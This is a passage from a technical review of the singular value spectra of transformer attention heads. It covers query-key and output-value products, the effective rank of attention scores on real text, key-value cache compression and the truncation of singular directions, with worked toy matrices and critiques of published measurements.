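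The gamma family also describes Lee's medians, although that study did not fit one. At α = 1 the gamma distribution is the exponential distribution. A fraction e^−t of the squared singular values then exceeds t times the mean, and they hold (1 + t)e^−t of the energy. This share is 0.9 at t = 0.532, where e^−t is 0.588. The energy rank at 90% should therefore be 38 for a head dimension of 64 and 75 for 128, and these are exactly the medians for the two LLaMA models. GPT-2 small calls for α = 4. The other thresholds agree nearly as well:

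| Share of energy | GPT-2 small | Gamma, α = 4 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gamma, α = 1 | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Gamma, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 29 | 28 | 57 | 56 |
| 90% | 49 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 75 | 75 |
| 95% | 55 | 55 | 44 | 45 | 88 | 90 |
| 99% | 61 | 61 | 54 | 55 | 107 | 110 |

The fit is weaker at the top of the spectrum, where learned outliers would appear. GPT-2's ten strongest directions hold 33% of the energy, compared with 29% under a gamma distribution with α = 4.

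The shape parameter is 4 in GPT-2 small, against a baseline of 6, and 1 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, against a baseline of 16. Pseudo-rank would show this clear difference between the models less well, because it is still about 0.84 for an exponential spectrum, compared with 0.94 for a random head. The query-key products that *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports as having nearly full pseudo-rank under default weight decay may therefore still have much steeper spectra than random heads.

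Spectral shape also varies with depth. In Llama 3.1 405B, layers 33 to 48 have unusually low excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tail is. For a gamma distribution, excess kurtosis equals 6/α, so low values mean a larger α and a more even spectrum. The spectra of the other layers fall off roughly as e^−t, like those of the median heads in the two smaller LLaMA models. The author suggests that the layers with more even spectra might do different jobs in different contexts.

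That suggestion is untested, as is any other link between a head's spectral class and its function. The proposed next step is to check whether heads with low α write directly towards the model's output while heads with high α gather information at particular positions, "or vice versa". The taxonomy was made without running the models on text or removing heads to see what they do. Two heads can have the same α and read entirely different features. A head's class might still help researchers decide which heads to examine first, as the author intends.

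### Heads that a median hides

A median doesn't show whether a few heads are unusual. If 20 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads had an energy rank of 1, the median would remain close to 66. Lee reports that the results on text vary little from one text to another, but doesn't report how much the results for the weights vary across heads. The taxonomy's layer-by-layer plots omit layers 0 and 1, where the most concentrated spectra tend to occur, because those layers distort the scale in some models.

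Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a plot of individual heads in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. The paper is mainly about the key-value cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which they propose to recompute from the residual stream when needed. They also measured the energy rank at 90% of query-key products in three small models. The random values in the table are again original estimates.

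| Model | Heads plotted | d_h | Mean energy rank at 90% | Random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 90 | 64 | 21.2 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 64 | 20.0 | 52 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 136 | 256 | 70.2 | 202 |

The paper's introduction lists the Gemma figure as a median, but the results section lists all three figures as means. The three figures are 27% to 33% of the head dimension and 35% to 42% of the random baseline, so these spectra are far steeper than those summarized by any of Lee's medians.

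All three models have heads whose query-key product has nearly a single direction, and these heads appear consistently in layer 0. The long tail that Qasim and colleagues describe contains few heads. In Gemma, 3 of 136 heads have an energy rank of 10 or below, and one of these, in layer 0, has an energy rank of 1. The researchers link such heads to attention sinks, tokens that receive attention when there is no useful information to retrieve, but they show only that the pattern is consistent with this explanation.

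The three low means are harder to explain than the tail. SmolLM2-135M has slightly more parameters than GPT-2 small and the same head dimension, yet its mean is 21, while GPT-2's median is 49. A few extreme heads can't account for this difference. About 58% of the heads would need rank 1 to bring the mean down to 21 if the rest had rank 49. Quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, doesn't explain the low means either. The Qwen and Gemma models were rounded to 4 bits, but SmolLM2 was at full precision, and rounding errors resemble random noise, which would normally raise the energy rank.

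The comparison also complicates the trend with size. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses 31% of its head dimension by this measure, while the larger Qwen2.5-3B uses 55% by Lee's. One possible cause is how the two studies treat shared keys. Lee treats every query head separately. Qasim and colleagues plot one value per key-value head, although each key head serves three query heads in SmolLM2, seven in Qwen2.5-0.5B and two in Gemma. In describing the computation, they don't specify which query matrix they paired with each key matrix. Running both procedures on one model would show whether the difference comes from the models or the methods. Gemma 3 normalizes its queries and keys, so its singular values are a less direct guide to attention.

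On text, some heads' queries and keys lie close to a single direction before rotary embeddings are applied, even though W_Q and W_K have much higher rank. Counting near-rank-1 products does not reliably find these heads. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes this in heads that attend to tokens at a fixed distance, a pattern that appears as a diagonal stripe in a plot of attention weights.

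### Whether the weights rule out compression

Lee argues that each direction of a flat spectrum holds about the same energy, so discarding some directions loses a proportional share of what the head can do. A fixed projection onto fewer dimensions therefore can't capture most of the interaction between queries and keys. Lee concludes that compression has to adapt to each context, and that methods that permanently reduce the head dimension are poorly suited to the weights.

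The measurements do not support the claim that discarding directions removes a proportional share of a head's energy. The weakest 24 of 64 directions (37.5%) hold 19% of the energy in GPT-2 small and only 8% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Mistral-7B, the weakest 88 of 128 directions (69%) hold 28%. Cutting each head of LLaMA-3.2-1B from 64 directions to 38 would remove 41% of the directions and keep 90% of the median head's energy. The spectra are still discouraging for the extreme compression Lee has in mind, from d_h directions to far fewer, because that requires a much larger cut.

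Shared keys and rotary embeddings limit the savings further in practice, and both obstacles would remain if the spectra were much steeper.

Even a perfectly flat spectrum rules out only a projection chosen from the weights alone. The discarded energy is proportional to the average squared error in the scores only if token vectors vary equally and independently in all directions. If a head has 64 equal singular values but the tokens it reads as queries have components along only ten of the left singular directions, removing the other 54 directions changes no score. Finding the ten requires sample text, but the resulting projection is fixed and works for every later input of the same kind.

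Lee also rules out fixed projections of this kind, arguing that the directions that matter change with every context. The paper shows that the number of directions needed hardly varies across five texts, but this could be true whether the directions stay the same or change, and the paper does not measure which.

Compression results are similarly mixed. *ARA* (2025), a method that learns how many singular values to keep in each weight matrix, kept few in the query and key matrices of LLaMA2-7B, but the key matrices were more important in Qwen3-8B. These matrices combine all the heads in a layer, so they can compress well because heads overlap, even if each head uses most of its own directions.

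A steep spectrum does not guarantee that compression is safe. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular directions of individual weight matrices with the directions along which activations vary most. The two overlap considerably wherever the spectrum departs from what a random matrix would give, including among the smallest singular values. Some directions with small singular values therefore line up with strong variation in the activations, and a compression method that ranks directions by energy would discard them first.

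## Singular value spectra of output-value products

Researchers have measured far fewer OV spectra than QK spectra, although OV is the simpler product. RoPE does not rotate values, so one matrix describes what a head copies at every distance. Value biases don't complicate the product either. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a value bias adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the head attends to, and Yamagiwa and colleagues show how to fold that vector into the output bias. But Lee and the study of the key-value cache computed energy ranks only for QK, and the spectral taxonomy also covers only QK. The evidence on OV comes from GPT-2 spectra, measurements of W_V and W_O taken separately, and averages over heads in a few small models.

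### A spectrum that looked flat

Millidge and Black (2022) were among the first to decompose transformer weights into singular directions. According to *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), they found that the directions were generally interpretable, but those of QK were not. The OV spectra of GPT-2 are easy to misread. A plot of all the singular values of the d-by-d product drops almost to zero after the 64th, because the head dimension is 64. On a logarithmic axis that reaches down to rounding error, this drop takes up most of the vertical range, so the first 64 values look almost equal, at about 10. If they were equal, the head would copy one 64-dimensional subspace into another with the same gain in every direction, and its individual singular directions would mean nothing.

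Plotted on their own, the first 64 singular values decay roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with clear gaps between neighbours, and the shape is similar across heads. The table gives rough estimates for a head whose singular values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6, alongside values for the random head with GPT-2 small's dimensions from the earlier comparison of measures.

| Measure, for d_h = 64 | Exponential decay from 10 to 0.6 | Random head |
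|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 12 | 32 |
| Participation ratio | 22 | 55 |
| Energy rank at 90% | 26 | 51 |
| Values needed for 95% of the plain sum | 51 | 60 |
| Entropy rank | 48 | 63 |

The starting value of 10 is only a reading from the misleading plot. If the strongest singular value were 5, the energy rank would be 33, and if it were 20, the energy rank would be 21. All of these are well below 49, the median that Lee found for QK in GPT-2 small, so OV may have a steeper spectrum than QK in GPT-2. The evidence is weak because it combines an approximate curve with a median from another study, and the two studies may have treated the normalization gains differently.

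### Ranks of the separate factors

The separate factors of GPT-2 small's heads have mean entropy ranks close to 64, though some heads are well below that, especially in W_O. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured these ranks to check whether each factor spans a 64-dimensional subspace, as their method assumes. A standard numerical test gave every matrix a rank of exactly 64, although a few singular values are close to zero.

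A mean near 64 says little about the OV products. If W_V and W_O both have exact rank 64, so does their product, but their effective ranks do not determine the product's effective rank. Take a head with d = 3 and d_h = 2, and let W_V have rows (4, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0). Its singular values are 4 and 1, and its entropy rank is 1.65. Now compare two choices of W_O, which have the same singular values as W_V:

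- With rows (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the product has singular values 16 and 1, and its entropy rank is 1.25.
- With rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), the product has singular values 4 and 4, and its entropy rank is 2.

When the strong directions of the output and value matrices align, the singular value spectrum of their product is more concentrated than that of either matrix. If each matrix's strong directions instead align with the other's weak ones, the unevenness in their singular values cancels. When a matrix is rank-deficient, even the exact rank of the product depends on the alignment. For example, the product of two rank-one matrices can have rank one or be zero.

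Trained models seem to be closer to the first case. Weight decay favours balanced factors, whose strong directions line up and whose singular values are the square roots of the product's. Kobayashi and colleagues found evidence of this balance in Llama 2 7B. In the first head of each layer, most columns of W_V had nearly the same squared length as the matching rows of W_O. Across all heads, the sum of the product's singular values was almost equal to half the sum of the two factors' squared Frobenius norms. The two quantities are equal only when the factors are balanced.

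The two sets of GPT-2 measurements are compatible if GPT-2's factors are also balanced. For example, if a product's singular values fell exponentially from 10 to 0.6, those of its balanced factors would fall from about 3.2 to 0.8. Each factor would have an entropy rank of 59, close to the maximum of 64, but the product would have an entropy rank of 48 and a 90% energy rank of only 26. Measuring only the factors would therefore miss most of the concentration in the product's spectrum.

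### Layer-wide matrices

Other studies measure the matrices of a whole layer, in which all its heads are stacked side by side. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, analysed eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and kinds of text. The entropy rank of the layer-wide W_O falls in the last few layers, while the matrix's overall size grows almost linearly with depth. The entropy rank of the combined query, key and value matrix falls less. Late layers therefore seem to write more strongly but along fewer directions. The outliers in GPT-2's QK spectra, by contrast, are most common in the earliest layers. Garbers and Oh call their interpretation qualitative and acknowledge that W_V belongs more naturally with W_O than with the queries and keys.

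*Q-First* (Fan, 2026) separates the value matrix from the other two. The paper is mainly about running the attention and feed-forward layers of a language model on different machines, but an appendix compares the stable ranks of the released Qwen3-0.6B with those of a randomly initialized model and a model of the same shape trained on only 372 million tokens.

| Layer-wide matrix | Random | 372 million tokens | Released model |
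|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 350.7 | 43.3 | 47.6 |
| W_K | 258.9 | 29.5 | 44.1 |
| W_V | 257.6 | 55.9 | 145.5 |

In the released model, the value matrix has about three times the stable rank of the query and key matrices. The stable rank of W_V is 56% of its random baseline, compared with 14% for W_Q and 17% for W_K. Fan attributes this gap to long training rather than the architecture, because the three matrices are much closer in the briefly trained model. However, that model already shows part of the gap, with W_V at 22% of its random baseline and the other two at 11% to 12%. Training length may also not be the only cause, because Fan's training runs used Wikipedia text and kept the token embeddings frozen, unlike ordinary pretraining.

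A high stable rank for a layer's stacked value matrix can mean that each head uses many directions or that the heads overlap little, so it does not give the rank of individual heads. Suppose two heads each read two orthogonal directions with equal strength. The stacked matrix has a stable rank of 2 if both heads read the same two directions and 4 if all four directions are mutually orthogonal, but each head's own value matrix has a stable rank of 2 in both cases.

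The layer-wide figure also depends on the relative scale of each head's W_V and W_O. Multiplying one head's W_V by ten and dividing its W_O by ten leaves every OV product unchanged, but that head's strongest direction would then dominate the stacked value matrix and lower its stable rank. In Qwen3-0.6B, two query heads share each value head, so both of their W_O blocks would have to be divided by ten. Fan did not measure W_O, so the results can't be converted into OV spectra.

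Fan also warns against treating stable rank as the number of directions needed to represent a matrix. The query and key matrices have stable ranks below 50, but capturing 99% of their energy requires 918 directions. Truncating any of the three matrices to rank 48 badly damages the model.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

Interpretability papers often report the eigenvalues of an OV product instead of its singular values. The product maps one residual stream vector to another, so its input and output can be compared directly. If a head with OV product M turns x into λx, then x is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means the head writes in the same direction it read, and a negative one means it writes in the opposite direction. A complex pair of eigenvalues means the head rotates vectors within a plane, usually with some stretching.

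Elhage and colleagues use positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying. They first multiply the OV product on one side by the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and on the other by the unembedding matrix, which turns vectors into predictions. An eigenvector is then a weighted set of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to those tokens raises their own predicted probability, at least on average. They also found heads that have large negative OV eigenvalues and attend mostly to the current token. They suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream to make room for more.

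A common summary of a head's OV eigenvalues is their sum divided by the sum of their magnitudes, Σ λ_k / Σ |λ_k|. It is 1 when all nonzero eigenvalues are positive, −1 when all are negative, and usually near 0 for a random head. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) examines eigenvalues in a one-layer, two-head model that learned to pick the right name to complete a sentence mentioning two people. One head's OV eigenvalues indicate only copying, while the other's indicate a mixture of copying and rotation.

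Eigenvalues do not measure how many directions a head uses. Consider an OV product with rows

(0, 10), (0, 0).

A two-by-two output-value matrix that turns the token (1, 0) into (0, 10) and the token (0, 1) into zero has singular values 10 and 0, so it has one strong channel, but both of its eigenvalues are 0. The head reads the first coordinate and writes to the second, so applying the matrix twice gives zero. A two-by-two matrix with no nonzero eigenvalue can have only one such channel, but a head in GPT-2 small could have 64 by reading 64 of the 768 dimensions and writing to 64 others perpendicular to them. All 64 singular values could then be large while every eigenvalue was zero. This would be a sensible design for a head that stores information about an earlier token separately from information about the current one.

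Two matrices can also have the same singular values but different eigenvalues. The matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 10) copies every vector and has eigenvalues 10 and 10. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (−10, 0) rotates every vector by 90 degrees and has eigenvalues 10i and −10i. Both have singular values 10 and 10, and therefore the maximum effective rank by every measure, but the copying summary is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

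In a random head, the reading and writing directions are nearly perpendicular. Its eigenvalues are those of the 64-by-64 matrix W_O W_V, plus extra zeros. For Gaussian factors, the nonzero eigenvalues fill a disk whose radius is about √(d_h/d) times the root-mean-square singular value. In GPT-2 small, this factor is 0.29, and the squared magnitudes of the eigenvalues add up to only about 4% of the sum of the squared singular values. A trained head whose eigenvalues are nearly as large as its singular values must therefore have learned to write in the directions it reads from, which cannot be determined from its singular values alone.

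*SAKI-RoPE* (2026) plots the decay of singular values against that of eigenvalues for all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B, but only for the matrices that determine attention scores. The same plot for output-value products would show how much of each head's capacity goes to copying and how much to moving information into other directions.

### QK and OV in the same models

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* gives the most direct comparison of the two products in recent models, reporting their average pseudo-rank in layers 5 and 15 for models of the OLMo 2 and Llama 2 designs. At the default weight decay of 0.1, QK and OV are both close to full rank in the OLMo-2-1B models trained for the paper and in the released OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on far more text. Their pseudo-ranks diverge only under stronger weight decay, which lowers that of QK much more than that of OV. Kobayashi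 and colleagues had earlier found that in language models with 125 million parameters, a decay of 0.1 already reduced both ranks noticeably compared with no decay.

A high pseudo-rank does not rule out a steep spectrum for either OV or QK. The exponential GPT-2 spectrum estimated above still has a pseudo-rank of 51/64, or 0.80. The averages for OLMo 2 show that neither product has collapsed to a few directions in most heads, but they cannot show which has the steeper spectrum.

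Medians for OV like those Lee gives for QK do not seem to exist for any current model, but they would take little computation to produce. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores how strongly each component of a model can pass information to each later one, in seven models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. The score weights every OV direction by its share q_k of the product's energy, and the participation ratio is 1 / Σ q_k². Wang also computes how much each score would vary if the directions were random, which requires the same Σ q_k². The whole calculation takes 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card, so comparing the participation ratios of its QK and OV products head by head would take almost no extra computation.

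## The rank of attention scores on real text

For a text of L tokens, an attention head computes an L-by-L matrix of scores. This matrix can have a far lower effective rank than the head's QK product, because the token vectors of a real text vary more in some directions than in others.

### From token vectors to scores

Let X be the L-by-d matrix whose rows are the token vectors of the text. The scores are then

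S = X (W_Q W_K^T) X^T / √d_h.

S is the product of an L-by-d_h matrix of queries and a d_h-by-L matrix of keys, so its rank is at most d_h however long the text is. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the tighter limit that the rank of S cannot exceed the rank of either the query matrix or the key matrix.

Take a head with d = d_h = 2 whose QK product is the identity matrix, which has the flattest possible spectrum. The text has four tokens: (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). Leaving out the factor √d_h, the score matrix has rows

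(17, 15, −15, −17), (15, 17, −17, −15), (−15, −17, 17, 15), (−17, −15, 15, 17).

Every entry of the score matrix lies within 1 of either 16 or −16. The singular values are 64 and 4, and the first holds 99.6% of the energy, so one direction almost reproduces the matrix. The energy rank at 90% is 1 for the scores and 2 for the QK product.

The tokens spread four times as far along the first coordinate as along the second. This ratio enters the score through both the query and the key, so it is squared to 16 in the singular values, and squared again to 256 in the energy. Moderate unevenness in the token vectors therefore becomes much greater in the scores. Suppose a head has 64 equal singular values, and the spread of the tokens along its directions falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, on both the query and the key side. It then takes six directions to capture 90% of the tokens' energy, but only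 one to capture 90% of the energy in the scores.

A component that all token vectors share has a further effect. Write each token as x_i = m + z_i, where m is the average token vector, and write M for the QK product. The numerator of the score is

m M m^T + z_i M m^T + m M z_j^T + z_i M z_j^T.

As with query and key biases, the softmax cancels the first two terms, and the third adds the same pattern of scores over the attended tokens for every query. However complicated that pattern is, it adds only one direction to the score matrix. If m is large, this direction can hold most of the matrix's energy.

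### Lee's five texts

Lee measured the attention scores of the same five models whose weight spectra the study reports, using 256-token excerpts from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, Adam Smith and the King James Bible. For each head and text, Lee computed the scores, with rotary embeddings where the model uses them, and subtracted the mean of each row, since adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the softmax. This is the same as subtracting the average key from every key, so it cannot raise the rank. The table gives medians over all heads and texts, with the QK product in the last column for comparison.

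| Model | d_h | Energy in strongest direction | Energy rank at 80% | At 90% | At 95% | At 99% | QK product at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 72% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 49 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 43% | 5 | 8 | 13 | 23 | 38 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 42% | 5 | 11 | 18 | 39 | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 41% | 5 | 11 | 17 | 40 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 46% | 5 | 10 | 17 | 38 | 66 |

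At the 90% threshold, the weights need about 5 to 25 times as many directions as the scores. At 99%, the ratio falls to between 2.3 and 3.4. GPT-2 has the most concentrated scores at 90%, but it needs another 16 directions to reach 99%.

A short text by itself limits the effective rank of the scores, so they need a baseline too. If the queries and keys of 256 tokens were independent Gaussian vectors, the participation ratio would be d_h / (1 + 2 d_h/256), by the same derivation as for random weights. That is 43 for a head dimension of 64 and 64 for one of 128. Treating Lee's medians as the spectrum of one head gives participation ratios of about 1.8 for GPT-2 and 3.9 to 4.6 for the other models. These are this report's own estimates, but the difference is far too large to be due to the length of the text.

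Lee attributes the concentration to the text, not the weights. The four-token example shows that scores can be concentrated even when the weights are flat. But the weights still determine which variation among the tokens reaches the scores, and trained weights might amplify or suppress the common directions. Running the same token vectors through random query and key matrices would separate the two contributions, but Lee's comparison does not include this control.

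The alignment between weights and tokens matters a great deal in the fixed-distance heads that *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* describes. In the heads of Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that attend zero to four positions back, one direction holds on average more than 90% of the energy of either the queries or the keys, although neither the token vectors nor the weights have such low rank. In the other heads, the queries and keys have much higher rank. In the first layer, the paper traces the low rank to token vectors that all lie at a similar angle to one direction that the weights pick out, or, in Qwen2.5, to large query and key biases. The attention pattern persists when the prompt is a string of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the structure of language.

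With rotary embeddings, attention scores may not be low-rank even when the queries and keys are nearly constant. If all queries are identical and all keys are identical before rotation, the score depends only on the distance between two tokens, and each of the d_h/2 rotating planes can add two directions to the score matrix. Rotary embeddings may therefore be one reason Lee's four newer models need 8 to 11 directions while GPT-2 needs two, though the models differ in many other ways.

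Lee's score matrices also include the scores of tokens that come later in the text, which these models never use. In the companion paper, Lee compares the full matrix with the part the models do use, averaging over GPT-2, Pythia-410M and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Ten directions hold 94% of the energy of the full matrix but only 85% of the energy of the used part. Lee attributes this difference to centering each row over a different number of tokens, which shifts the rows by different amounts, but such shifts add at most one to the rank. A more likely cause is the sharp triangular edge that appears when zeros replace the unused scores. The full matrix is still the relevant one for storing shorter keys, because factoring it also gives every score the model needs.

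### What the softmax does to the discarded directions

A small error in the scores can matter because the softmax exponentiates them. Lee proves a bound on the resulting error in attention. Let p_i be the attention weights of token i, and let p_i^(r) be the weights after keeping only the r strongest directions of the score matrix. Then

Σ_j |p_ij − p_ij^(r)| ≤ (β/√L) (σ_{r+1} + σ_{r+2} + …),

where the σ's are singular values of the centered score matrix. The number β describes how far a singular direction concentrates on single tokens: no token may hold more than β/√L of a direction's squared length.

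In the proof, each discarded direction changes a score by at most its singular value times β/√L, so the right-hand side limits the change in any one score. After the softmax, the total change in the attention weights is at most the largest change in a score. Lee measured β only for attended tokens, where its median was between 2.5 and 5.6 and its maximum was 14, but the proof also requires it for attending tokens.

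At 256 tokens the bound is too loose to be useful. The left-hand side is at most 2, because two sets of weights that each sum to one cannot differ by more. If β = 2.5 and the discarded directions hold 2% of the energy, Lee's figure for r = 20, the right-hand side is at least 5.7 times the root-mean-square centered score. It therefore exceeds 2 unless the root-mean-square score is below about 0.35. In a LLaMA-3.2-1B head that Lee plots in the companion paper, the centered score of the first token averages about 6.1.

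The bound loosens as texts get longer, unless β falls fast enough to compensate. Lee also argues that the factor 1/√L makes the bound tighten with length, but the singular values of an L-by-L matrix with entries of a fixed typical size grow roughly in proportion to L if the rank is limited.

Lee's direct measurements are more informative. The table gives the range of the five models' medians. Half the summed error equals the share of attention that moves from one token to another.

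| Directions kept | Energy kept | Summed error, average row | Attention moved, average row | Summed error, worst row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90–98% | 0.31–0.46 | 16–23% | 0.90–1.31 |
| 20 | 96–99% | 0.18–0.29 | 9–15% | 0.52–0.84 |
| 40 | 99–100% | 0.05–0.14 | 3–7% | 0.16–0.39 |

An average error of 0.31 to 0.46 is not small on a scale that ends at 2, although Lee presents these errors as confirmation that the low-rank structure survives the softmax. With ten directions, a typical head sends about a fifth of its attention to the wrong tokens, and about half or more for the worst-affected token. The conditions were also favourable, because Lee chose the directions separately for each head and text after seeing the scores. A projection fixed in advance could keep no more energy than this.

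The errors don't show how much worse the model's predictions would be. Shifting attention between two tokens with similar value vectors hardly changes the head's output, and errors in successive layers may cancel or add up. Lee leaves both questions open.

### Longer texts

Modern models process texts far longer than 256 tokens. In the companion paper, Lee finds that the 20 strongest directions hold 98% of the score energy at 256 tokens and 96% at 512 to 1,024 tokens. The share outside them doubles from 2% to 4%, so longer texts use more directions, though the increase is slow.

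In November 2026, *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* added measurements of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. The stable rank and entropy rank of GPT-2's score matrices stay moderate as the text gets longer and do not grow in proportion to its length. On its own, this is weak evidence of concentration, because these matrices cannot have a rank above 64 at any length. The paper also notes that a low effective rank doesn't imply that a few directions are much stronger than the rest, since a smoothly declining spectrum can give the same value.

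Neither study covers texts of tens of thousands of tokens, the length at which memory becomes a serious problem. A text that long may change subject, language or format several times, and each change could bring new directions into use.

### Cached keys and values

Studies of the key-value cache cover longer texts, but they usually measure the effective rank of keys and values separately, not of attention scores. They consistently find that keys have lower effective rank than values.

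*SD-Cache* (2026) compares the ranks of keys and values across all 288 key-value heads of Qwen3-4B, using 12 documents of 768 tokens. It removes the first token, which often acts as an attention sink, and subtracts each document's average vector, so neither can account for the low rank. Out of 128 dimensions, the median energy rank at 90% is 43 for keys before rotary embeddings and 77 for values. Gaussian vectors would have a rank of 103.

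Abdali, Ko and Cameron (2026), in *AttSVD*, find the same ordering in Phi-4-14B on long prompts. They weight the keys by the queries that attend to them and the values by the attention they receive. Keeping 99.7% of the energy takes about 65 of 128 directions for keys and 127 for values. By default, their method uses the largest rank that any head in a layer needs, so 127 may describe the heads that need the most directions rather than typical ones. If the weighting uses every query, the weighted keys have exactly the same singular values as the uncentered score matrix. The 65 is therefore close to an energy rank of the scores, at a much stricter threshold than Lee's 90%.

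The two projects use different models and weightings, so their agreement is good evidence for the order. Fan's stable ranks for the weights of Qwen3-0.6B also support it. *ShadowKV* (2024) had already used the difference in a caching system that keeps a low-rank version of the keys on the graphics card and moves the full values to ordinary memory.

Keys can be more sensitive to truncation than values, even though their rank is lower. *PuzzleKV* (2026) factorizes the cache of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct page by page and tests it on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, with prompts of 16,000 tokens. The average score is 79.3 with 14 directions for keys and 12 for values, but 69.8 when those numbers are swapped. Increasing the values to 16 directions while leaving the keys at 12 raises the score only to 73.2. One likely reason is that an error in a key passes through the exponential in the softmax and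 can send attention to the wrong token, while an error in a value only enters a weighted average.

A matrix with low effective rank can also still have some energy in its remaining directions. In the companion paper, Lee concludes that a well-trained model uses every dimension of its key space, because the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the keys stays bounded as texts get longer. In GPT-2 the median ratio is 49 at 256 tokens. At that ratio, the weakest direction holds about 1/2,400 of the energy of the strongest, so the model uses every dimension only in the sense that the keys have full exact rank.

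### Whether idle directions serve other texts

A head may have 64 directions with substantial weight even when a text mostly uses two or eight of them. Lee proposes that the others allow the same head to handle different contexts.

The argument depends on different texts using different directions, but Lee measured only how many directions each text needs. Suppose a head needs ten directions for each text. If all five texts use the same ten, the other 54 go unused and flexibility is not the explanation. If each text uses its own ten, the five together need about 50.

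Two measurements would distinguish these cases: the effective rank of the scores when the queries and keys of many texts are combined, and the overlap between the directions that different texts use. *ShadowKV* measures this overlap for keys before rotary embeddings are applied, comparing the subspaces spanned by the strongest key directions of two sequences. The subspaces overlap strongly between a sequence and its own continuation, but not between different sequences. This supports Lee's explanation and suggests that a projection fitted to the start of a text may remain usable later in that text.

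The overlap test considers only keys, but a key direction that differs between texts doesn't affect the scores if no query has a component along it. The test also weights all retained directions equally. When a spectrum declines smoothly, other directions of nearly the same strength can easily replace the weaker retained ones, so two subspaces can overlap poorly even if each captures most of the energy of both texts. A better test would find the directions on one text and measure how much of another text's score energy they capture.

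To initialize its compression, *OjaKV* (2025) pools the queries and keys of many sampled sequences and keeps the fewest directions that reach an energy threshold. Comparing the number of directions kept with the number for each sequence alone would test the flexibility argument directly. The directions would be serving different texts if the pooled rank kept rising as sequences were added, but not if it levelled off near the rank for one sequence.

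Compression results give indirect evidence. Abdali and colleagues compare their method, which fits new directions to each prompt, with KQ-SVD, which fits one set on sample text and reuses it. They test both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and average the task scores over nine long-text tasks.

| Directions kept, of 128 | Uncompressed | Fitted to each prompt | KQ-SVD, fixed | *OjaKV*, updated as it reads |
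|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 102 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 42.9 |
| About 77 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 45.2 | 30.5 |

The advantage of fitting each prompt grows from 1.1 to 2.6 points as the number of directions falls, as expected if prompts need different directions. But the methods also differ in other ways. For example, Abdali and colleagues keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. *OjaKV* also adapts to the text but scores far below the fixed method, so adapting does not guarantee a better result.

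The same comparison counts against the strongest form of Lee's conclusion, that fixed projections cannot exploit the concentration in the scores. One fixed set of 77 directions retains 93% of the uncompressed model's average benchmark score across nine different tasks. The useful directions seem to change from text to text but overlap enough to allow moderate compression with a fixed set. How few directions can be kept depends on how much the weaker ones contribute to the model's predictions, which the energy of the attention scores does not measure.

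## Removing singular directions from trained heads

Truncation directly tests whether a model's predictions depend on a direction. The experimenter sets some of a trained head's singular values to zero, leaves the other weights unchanged, and measures how much worse the model performs. Retraining would make the result harder to interpret, because the remaining weights could compensate for the missing ones. In some published experiments, removing more than half of a head's directions barely affects performance, while in others removing half ruins the output. The experiments differ in which matrix they truncate, how many layers they truncate it in, and how they rank the directions.

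### The closest matrix and the least harm

The usual rule for choosing directions is to keep the r largest singular values and set the others to zero. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this gives the closest matrix of rank at most r to the original. If closeness is measured by the sum of squared differences between entries, the remaining error is σ_{r+1}² + σ_{r+2}² + …, which is the discarded energy. The same choice also minimizes the spectral norm of the error, the greatest length to which the error matrix can stretch a vector of length one, and the minimum is σ_{r+1}.

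For the toy head from the first section, whose query-key product has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) in its upper left block, the closest rank-one matrix has the rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). It keeps 45 of the 50 units of energy, or 90%, but can still lose the attention pattern on some texts. Suppose that every token is either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). Before division by √d_h, the query from (1, 0, 0) originally has a score of 3 with keys from the same token and 0 with keys from the other. With the rank-one matrix, both scores are 1.5, so the query no longer distinguishes the two tokens. Keeping only the weaker direction, which has the remaining 10% of the energy, gives scores of 1.5 and −1.5. The difference is still 3, so the softmax returns exactly the original attention weights.

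Discarding a small share of the energy can also cause large errors in the scores, because energy is a squared quantity. If the discarded directions hold 5% of the energy and tokens vary equally in all directions, the typical error in a score is √0.05, or 22% of the typical score. In a head whose scores typically lie 5 above or below their average, that is an error of about 1.1, enough to change one token's softmax weight relative to another by a factor of three.

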